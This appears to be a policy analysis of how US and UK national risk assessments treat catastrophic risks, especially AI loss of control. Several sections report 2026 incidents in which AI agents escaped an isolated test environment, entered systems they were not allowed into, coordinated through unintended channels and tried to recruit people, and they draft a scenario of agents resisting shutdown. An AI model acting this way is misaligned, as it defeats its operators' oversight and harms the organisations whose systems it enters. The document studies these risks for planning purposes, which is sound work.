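The most extreme events in the 2011 risk assessment included a 15-metre tsunami and a nuclear terrorist attack on a city. The assessment did not cover a nuclear war between states, an asteroid impact or a supervolcano. In the bipartisan Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for an assessment of such disasters, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*.

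The Act became law on 23 December 2022 and is now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the United States Code. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Existential risk is narrower, covering only outcomes that would result in human extinction. The Act's examples are severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

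The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA have to coordinate the assessment with officials from across the government, including the Defense, Energy and Health departments and the space agency NASA. Each report to Congress must include:

- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
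- separate estimates for the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next 10 years, and why
- an account of what limits the assessment and how to improve it

British officials generally excluded risks with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000, but the American list has no such minimum. Because rare disasters are hard to measure, Congress also required officials to describe the uncertainty and propose research that could reduce it.

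The law also requires DHS to supplement the federal government's emergency plans with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy must cover the supply of essential goods, public readiness, help from allies, and what to do if much of the country's critical infrastructure is destroyed or shut down for a long time.

The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years after that. The department published the first in late October 2024, about ten months late.

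### RAND's six hazards

The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for the department, produced the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It uses the Act's distinction between a catastrophe that sets back civilisation and one that ends humanity. It also discusses the collapse of civilisation and different interpretations of human extinction.

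These definitions affect the numbers. A war that destroyed every large city but left farming communities alive would be a global catastrophe but not extinction. Two experts who agreed on the chance of such a war could still give different figures if one estimated "catastrophic risk" and the other "existential risk", so a total that mixed the two definitions would be meaningless.

The report covers artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Five of these come from the Act's list, and AI replaces the Act's broader category of emerging technologies. For each, the report describes what causes the risk, how uncertain it is and whether it is likely to change over the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible", according to RAND's description.

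RAND reported that overall global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade. The researchers did not expect the risk from supervolcanoes or from asteroids and comets to rise, so the increase must come from one or more of the other four hazards. People have much more influence over those four, which makes them harder to predict but easier to reduce.

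Experts can judge that a risk is rising even if they cannot say how large it is. If more countries acquired nuclear weapons, that would be a reason to think nuclear war had become more likely, whatever its original probability. But a budget official also needs to know the size of the increase, because a doubling from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 over 30 years calls for a different response from a doubling from 5% to 10%.

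RAND summarises the researchers' five recommendations. They want the government to include comprehensive risk assessments in its management of these risks, fund a larger coordinated research programme and cooperate more with other countries. They also recommend plans for risks where there is enough evidence, and methods for planning under uncertainty that research will not remove. The last two complement each other, because a government that waited for good evidence about every catastrophe might never prepare for the least understood ones.

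### AI as a hazard and as a cause of other hazards

The Dutch assessment treats AI as a driver of other risks, while RAND lists it beside nuclear war and pandemics. Both approaches are reasonable, because AI could lead to a catastrophe in several ways. Someone could use an AI system to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. A military system could give a false warning that led to nuclear war. People could also lose control of an advanced system. The Act mentions both intentional and accidental threats, and covers the development of a technology as well as its use.

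In the first two cases, the catastrophe might be a pandemic or a nuclear war, which have their own entries. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophic pandemic over 30 years is 2% without AI and 3% with it. The chance of nuclear war is 3% without AI and 3.5% with it. Loss of control adds a separate 1% chance of catastrophe:

| Cause of catastrophe | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 3% |
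| Nuclear war | 3% | 3.5% |
| Loss of control | None | 1% |
| **At least one of them** | **4.9%** | **7.3%** |

The total assumes that the three risks are independent. AI adds 2.4 percentage points to it, but only about 1 point of that comes from loss of control. An AI entry that covered only loss of control would show less than half of AI's effect. If analysts entered the full effect there but kept the higher pandemic and nuclear figures, they would count part of the risk twice.

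The better presentation depends on the decision. Officials who want to stop engineered pandemics need the total chance of one from all causes, while those considering rules for AI developers need the difference between the two columns, which a list of separate hazards does not show.

Any single probability for AI would also be hard to defend. Scientists can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from craters and counts of objects in space, but no AI catastrophe has happened. The risk depends on systems that do not exist yet and on how companies, governments and attackers respond to them. Two forecasters who agreed about the technology could reasonably give very different numbers if one expected strong safeguards and the other expected none.

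The Act allows for this by calling for separate estimates only where they are feasible and credible, but it also calls for an expert estimate of the total risk over 30 years. If the experts have no figure for AI, they must either leave it out of the total, which treats it as zero, or include a guess that readers cannot see. The 2011 assessment had a similar problem with cyber attacks and space weather, which it left off its charts because the data were poor. A wide range for AI, with the assumptions behind each end, would be more useful than no estimate.

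The ten-year interval between reports is another weakness. It may suit supervolcanoes, whose risk hardly changes in a decade, but a judgement about AI from 2024 could become outdated well before the next report is due in December 2033. Congress could keep the ten-year cycle for the full report and require more frequent updates for hazards that change quickly.

Meanwhile, American resilience policy has presented AI mainly as an opportunity. In the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), President Trump writes that his administration is speeding up the construction of AI infrastructure. The strategy calls for "trustworthy" American AI to strengthen the country's resilience, but does not discuss AI as a possible cause of catastrophe.

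### A register for infrastructure

On 18 March 2025, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which gave his national security adviser 240 days, until 13 November 2025, to coordinate the development of a national risk register with the budget director and other agencies. The register should cover "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure", as well as to related systems and the people who use them, in a form that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies" those risks. Officials must revise it at least every four years.

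The order does not explicitly require anyone to publish the register, but it did require the national security adviser to publish a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. That strategy came out about a year late, on 24 June 2026 according to IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats* (2026).

In the strategy, the White House still refers to the "implementation of a National Risk Register" as a future step. No public register seems to have appeared by early October 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline. Officials may have finished a classified version or an internal draft, but states and companies could use it to plan investments only if the government shared it with them.

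The White House wants the register's figures to inform intelligence agencies, private and state investment, and federal budget priorities. This purpose is more explicitly financial than the British register's, and it calls for estimates of expected loss. Officials would also need to know what each protective measure costs and how much it reduces the risk, as FEMA pointed out in its account of the 2011 assessment.

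For hurricanes, such a calculation could start with the storms listed for 1991 to 2010, which caused about $340 billion in direct losses, or $17 billion a year. If future losses were similar, a $1 billion programme that reduced them by 1% would save $170 million a year and pay for itself in about six years. To compare this programme with one that mainly prevents pandemic deaths, officials would have to put a monetary value on a life, which the 2011 analysts refused to do.

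The wording of the order could also leave out important risks. "Natural and malign" does not obviously include accidents, although the 2011 assessment covered four kinds, including dam failures and chemical spills. A pandemic is natural, but it mostly harms people rather than infrastructure. If officials counted only damage to power, water and transport, pandemics could rank low, even though they had the most expected deaths in the 2011 assessment.

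The White House also wants to abandon the "all-hazards" approach, in which governments prepare capabilities that are useful in many different emergencies. In the 2026 strategy, it argues that this approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and that spending should go where it reduces risk most. By contrast, DHS concluded in 2011 that the country needed an all-hazards approach because so many hazards posed a significant risk. Governments can combine the two by using expected losses to guide prevention and shared capabilities to respond to emergencies.

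The strategy is harder to reconcile with the 2022 Act. The White House wants officials to quantify risk from realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", but Congress asked for a list that includes even very unlikely catastrophes. The strategy does not define "extreme" or name any scenario it would exclude. Requiring good evidence would be reasonable, but some extreme scenarios would meet that requirement, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which has happened before.

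The administration's own division of responsibilities is a reason to include such disasters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) presents the order as a way to help states, local governments and citizens prepare for emergencies such as cyber attacks and bad weather. Under the 2026 strategy, Washington would concentrate on events that no state can manage alone. As states take over more of the ordinary emergencies, rare and very large disasters make up more of the federal government's remaining work.

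## Artificial intelligence in the UK register since 2023

British officials have named artificial intelligence (AI) in every National Risk Register since August 2023, but have never placed it on the matrix. They class it as a chronic risk and, in the 2026 edition, also describe how it makes cyber attacks worse. The American assessment of 2024 treats AI as a hazard in its own right, alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The public UK register has no scenario for loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The science department has kept a separate register of AI risks that includes it.

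### From a mention to a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). The government wrote that AI brought opportunities and a range of potential risks, such as an increase in harmful misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, and that its wider effects were uncertain. Much of the passage was about policy, including plans for the first global summit on AI safety and for a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* pointed out that the government did not assess in detail how AI could threaten the country.

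Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a subcommittee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Three years later, as a senior minister, Jones defended the 2026 edition in Parliament and said that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

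In 2023 the government described the effects of AI as both chronic and acute, but it listed AI only as a chronic risk. It did the same in the January 2025 edition. Chronic risks have no scenario, likelihood or impact score, so readers could not tell whether the government considered AI a greater risk than, for example, heavy snow.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025 does not score AI either. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced it using a different method, which they developed because the register's scoring is poorly suited to chronic risks.

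They began by reviewing the research on each risk, and asked academics and officials across government to challenge their reading of it. Next they considered how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios where they could and holding workshops where there were none. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They published a short profile for 25 of the 26 risks. The other, the use of end-to-end encryption, is still under review.

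The AI profile focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses that reduce tax revenue, and the use of AI by cyber attackers. Officials expect that easier access to AI could help less sophisticated attackers in the short term. Over the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on limits to misuse.

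On the map of connections, officials link AI to five other chronic risks and two acute ones. The acute ones are a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, the latter because someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

A department can use the profile as a checklist of the ways AI might affect its work, but not to judge how large those effects would be or whether AI deserves more money than foodborne disease, which is on the same list.

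The profile has also dated quickly. Many of its sources are from 2023 or earlier, and its examples of what AI can do include passing exams and making images from written instructions. By September 2026, the AI minister was describing systems that worked on a task for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

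Officials do write in the profile that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but they do not mention loss of control.

### Where AI enters a cyber attack's score

The main change in 2026 affects risks that already have scores. The UK Government gives cyber attacks as its example of an acute risk that AI makes worse. AI can automate the launch of an attack, which makes attacks faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people attempt them. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*, ministers cited the growing sophistication and availability of AI tools when they added cyber attacks on water, police and data infrastructure to the register.

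In the data infrastructure scenario, attackers strike one or more colocation data centres, where many companies rent space for their computers, and steal customer data or intellectual property. Infosecurity Magazine reports that recovery could take weeks and restoring the information could take years. The government rates the impact as moderate and puts the likelihood at 5% to 25% over two years.

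The likelihood of an attack depends on intent, capability and vulnerability, and AI mainly affects capability. It can make existing groups more likely to succeed and allow attempts by groups that previously lacked the skills.

Suppose eight groups might attack British data centres within two years. Each has a 50% chance of deciding to do so, a 10% chance of having the skills and, if it has both, a 20% chance of getting past the defences. Each group's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The table shows how AI could change this invented estimate:

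| Situation | Groups | Chance of having the skills | Chance of beating the defences | At least one success in two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 8 | 10% | 20% | 7.7% | 4 |
| AI helps existing groups | 8 | 30% | 20% | 21.6% | 4 |
| AI also brings in new groups | 12 | 30% | 20% | 30.6% | 5 |
| Defenders use AI too | 12 | 30% | 10% | 16.6% | 4 |

In the second row AI has almost tripled the likelihood, but the score is still four. By the last row the score is back to four, although a successful attack is still more than twice as likely as before AI. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that AI had made no lasting difference.

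The last row describes a realistic possibility. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government has used frontier AI in two pilot schemes that helped it find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, provides officials with some evidence about capability. In May 2026 it published an estimate of the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

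At that rate, the length would increase about 28-fold over the two-year assessment period. Even a one-year-old estimate of attackers' capability would predate a fivefold increase in length. But a model that can complete a task 28 times as long does not make an attack 28 times as likely, because an attacker also needs access to the model, a motive and a target with a weakness. The tests are evidence of capability, which is one of the three factors, and assessors still have to judge how much it changes the overall likelihood.

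More recent figures suggest that the cyber entries may already need reviewing again. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six combined. Investigators looking harder for signs of AI may account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Burnham also disclosed that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. LBC reported that the government took services offline as a precaution, that payments continued, and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. The attack was apparently much milder than the register's cyber scenarios.

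The public documents do not include estimates with and without AI for any cyber entry, so readers cannot tell how much AI contributes to a score. They contain even less information about biological attacks. Officials identified a link between AI and these attacks in 2025, but the 2026 guide does not include an explanation of whether AI has changed their likelihood.

### The register that includes loss of control

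In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios for AI loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer directly. In his written reply of 25 February, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), he said the government kept every risk under review and had covered the challenges of AI in its analysis of chronic risks. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

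His first reference, the chronic risks analysis, does not mention loss of control in its AI profile. The department's register is the only other reference that might describe such a scenario.

Little about that register is public. Jarvis wrote that it covers the full range of AI risks that could affect the UK, across national security, defence, the economy and society. He did not describe any of the loss-of-control scenarios or say whether they have likelihood and impact scores. The central team that the government promised in 2023 may have created the register. If the department uses its own scales, its scores would not be comparable with those in the National Risk Register.

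Ministers do not seem to have released any more of it since July 2026. It is also unclear who is now responsible for it. Narayan was a junior minister in the science department in March, but he issued his September statement through the Cabinet Office.

A question submitted on the same day as Mohamed's was about how the science department defined AI loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals. He gave no definition and did not say whether departments shared one.

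In June, members of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would set "red lines" for AI systems in the UK, and whether it would get legal power to delay a dangerous model. The minister replied that AISI already tested models before release and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with risks in their own fields, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A red line would serve partly as a risk threshold, since it would fix in advance how much danger the government would tolerate.

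The same debate covered an event similar to one that Siân Berry and her colleagues had wanted in the register. A peer said President Trump had given the American developer Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, from everyone except US citizens. The minister confirmed that both had become unavailable worldwide. The order is evidence that a foreign government can cut off a digital service in the UK at very short notice, although it was not aimed at Britain and another peer said it was a response to security flaws.

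### An acute entry, field by field

To score loss of control, officials would have to describe it as a specific event. This is one possible draft, with an invented scenario:

| Field | Draft entry | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI agents working for a company break into other organisations' systems and spread. They keep operating for two weeks after the company tries to stop them, and disrupt hospitals and payments. | Good for the early stages, none for the later ones |
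| Assessment period | Two or five years | Neither clearly fits |
| Likelihood | Unknown | Some incidents to count, but no rate at which they become emergencies |
| Impact | Moderate to catastrophic | Estimates for similar disruption with other causes |
| Response capability | Detect the agents, disconnect them, find any copies and restore services | Existing plans and known gaps |

#### Scenario

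An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported that agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan told Parliament that one agent had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Others had reached real systems they were not supposed to enter. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. Some had tried to get people to act for them.

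The best-known case involved OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its main database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Only the first half of the draft scenario therefore has precedents. Narayan's account contains no case in which agents kept going for weeks after their operators tried to stop them, or in which a hospital lost services.

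Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. In October the Cabinet Office described it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Several of the summer incidents would fit that description. If the definition also requires that people cannot readily regain control, those incidents probably do not count, and loss of control has apparently never happened. Officials would have to choose between these definitions before estimating a likelihood.

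#### Likelihood

Nobody intends the harm in the draft scenario, so it is an accident, which suggests assessing it over five years. But AI capabilities are changing quickly, and quick change is the reason attacks are assessed over two years. Like attackers, agents can also look for ways around obstacles.

Officials could start from the number of breakouts. If *n* of them happen in the assessment period, and each has an independent chance *c* of growing into the emergency, the likelihood is

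1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

Suppose there are five breakouts a year:

| Chance that a breakout becomes the emergency | Likelihood over two years | Score | Likelihood over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 0.1% | Just under 1% | 2 | 2.5% | 3 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 4 | 22% | 4 |

The score ranges from one to four depending on *c*, and the five harmless breakouts so far rule out only very high values of *c*. If *c* were as high as 45%, five breakouts in a row would still end without an emergency about one time in twenty.

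The incidents are also a poor sample of ordinary use, because all of them arose in testing or development, and in some cases the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Narayan thought that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, which is a reason to expect fewer breakouts where operators are careful. But he also noted that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards, so ordinary defences did not keep the agents out. The number of breakouts could also rise simply because companies use more agents.

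Requiring companies to report every breakout, including near misses, would improve the estimate, because officials could record how far each one went. Suppose one in five reached an outside system, one in twenty of those spread to several organisations, and one in ten of those resisted attempts to stop them. Then *c* would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Officials would have data on the first stages long before a disaster, and would need expert judgement only for the last stage.

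The government promised in October to consider how organisations could identify and report near misses. Reporting is not yet compulsory, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

#### Impact

Impact is easier to estimate, because officials can borrow from other entries. A hospital that loses its computers faces similar problems whether the cause is a software fault, a criminal or an AI agent. The draft takes its impact range from the 2026 entry for a failure of digital systems, which covers communications, emergency services, transport, border control and finance. An AI agent that disabled the same systems would do about the same harm, although recovery could take longer if it interfered with the repairs.

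The register's impact scale only works for disasters of familiar size. Some researchers worry about a permanent, worldwide loss of control of AI, which the register would give an impact score of five, the same as a national power failure.

#### Response capability

The evidence is strongest in this field. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In August, the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on deploying agents securely. It is also working with AISI on how the government should respond when agents cause an incident, because such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments are used to.

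After its own incident, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting its agents' access to the internet, monitoring tests as they happen and isolating the agents more securely. Other organisations could adopt the same measures, so an entry could list them as ways to prevent the scenario.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the government has no adequate power to stop or restrict the use of a dangerous model, and no legal right to examine one before release. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, so their developers cannot switch off every copy. Planners can prepare for these problems without knowing how likely the scenario is.

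### Whether to score it

If the register listed AI as an acute risk, the Cabinet Office's rules would require a single department to plan for it and submit its assessment to outside experts. At present, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Cabinet Office and the AI minister share the work.

Adding loss of control to the agreed list of national emergencies would also give officials a reason to include it in exercises. In 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in the UK's largest home defence exercise in decades, which will test the response to cyber and other threats. Officials could add an incident with AI agents now, but they are more likely to do so if the list contains one.

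Publishing an AI scenario would give Parliament something definite to question, since MPs cannot examine a scenario in a register they have not seen. The committee of MPs thinks ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which AI risks society should accept, and it criticised the lack of defined thresholds. Leaving a scenario out can also discourage preparation, as the lack of a coronavirus scenario did before 2020.

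The government has funded incident response without an acute entry, so an entry may not be needed for that purpose. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that the October measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, and a score on the matrix would not provide any of these either.

Another serious objection to a scored entry for AI is the lack of past cases from which to estimate likelihood. It is not decisive, because a national power failure has no precedent in Great Britain either and still has a score. But engineers understand how a grid fails, while researchers have no comparable model of how an AI incident grows into a national emergency.

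It would be harder to agree on the scenario. Experts who expect agents to cause little more than expensive computer failures would choose something like the draft above. Those who fear that AI could permanently escape human control would think that the draft left out the main danger. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, AISI wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that this remained "highly uncertain".

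If officials chose the milder scenario, planners might treat it as the whole risk, as they once treated SARS as a guide to every new coronavirus. Most departments would not know what to do with the worst scenario.

The third difficulty is that an entry for rogue agents would overlap with existing ones. A rogue agent might cause a digital failure or carry out what looks like a cyber attack, and the register already covers both, so officials would have to show that a new entry needed different planning. Whether a rogue agent is responsible may make little difference to a hospital manager, but it would make a large difference to the people trying to end the incident, because they would need the developer's help, might have to search for copies of the agent, and could not deter or arrest it.

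Officials could use the register's linked scenarios to deal with this. They could add an incident with AI agents as a version of the digital failure entry, give it a wide likelihood range, and explain which capabilities it needs that an ordinary IT failure does not. The evidence from the summer of 2026 is good enough to support such an entry, but not a likelihood score for a worldwide or permanent loss of control. A single figure for that would mostly reflect which experts the officials had asked.

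### Scenarios without probabilities

The more extreme versions still need planning. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* recommends an exercise based on a Government Office for Science toolkit for thinking about the future without assigning probabilities. A group picks several chronic risks and writes short accounts of how they might combine. It keeps the most challenging account and works out the consequences over the next one, three, five and twenty years. Finally, it decides what to change now, what to prepare for later and what to stop doing, and chooses three priorities.

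The published example combines AI, cyber attacks and a shortage of skilled workers. In it, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Companies cannot hire enough security staff, and many remain exposed. The shortage is a large part of the problem here, though an ordinary cyber entry might treat it as background, so training more specialists becomes an obvious response.

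A group could treat loss of control in the same way. In the first year, agents might break out of a test and do little damage. A few years later, hospitals and banks might depend on similar agents and be unable to switch them off without losing services. By then the cheapest protection, a manual alternative, might be gone because nobody had practised it. The group could see that this alternative is easier to preserve now than to rebuild later, even if its members disagreed about how likely the sequence is.

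However, a minister could not use such an exercise to choose between AI and flood defences. Participants could also make any outcome look important by writing a vivid enough story about it. The toolkit's instruction to keep the most challenging scenario makes this more likely, although the toolkit also warns against entirely utopian or dystopian stories.

Scenarios are most useful for finding measures that would help in many futures. For AI agents, these include reliable ways to disconnect them, fast ways to contact developers abroad, and essential services that staff can run by hand for a few days. Being able to run services by hand would also help after a cyber attack or a power failure, so its value does not depend on the estimated chance of losing control of AI.
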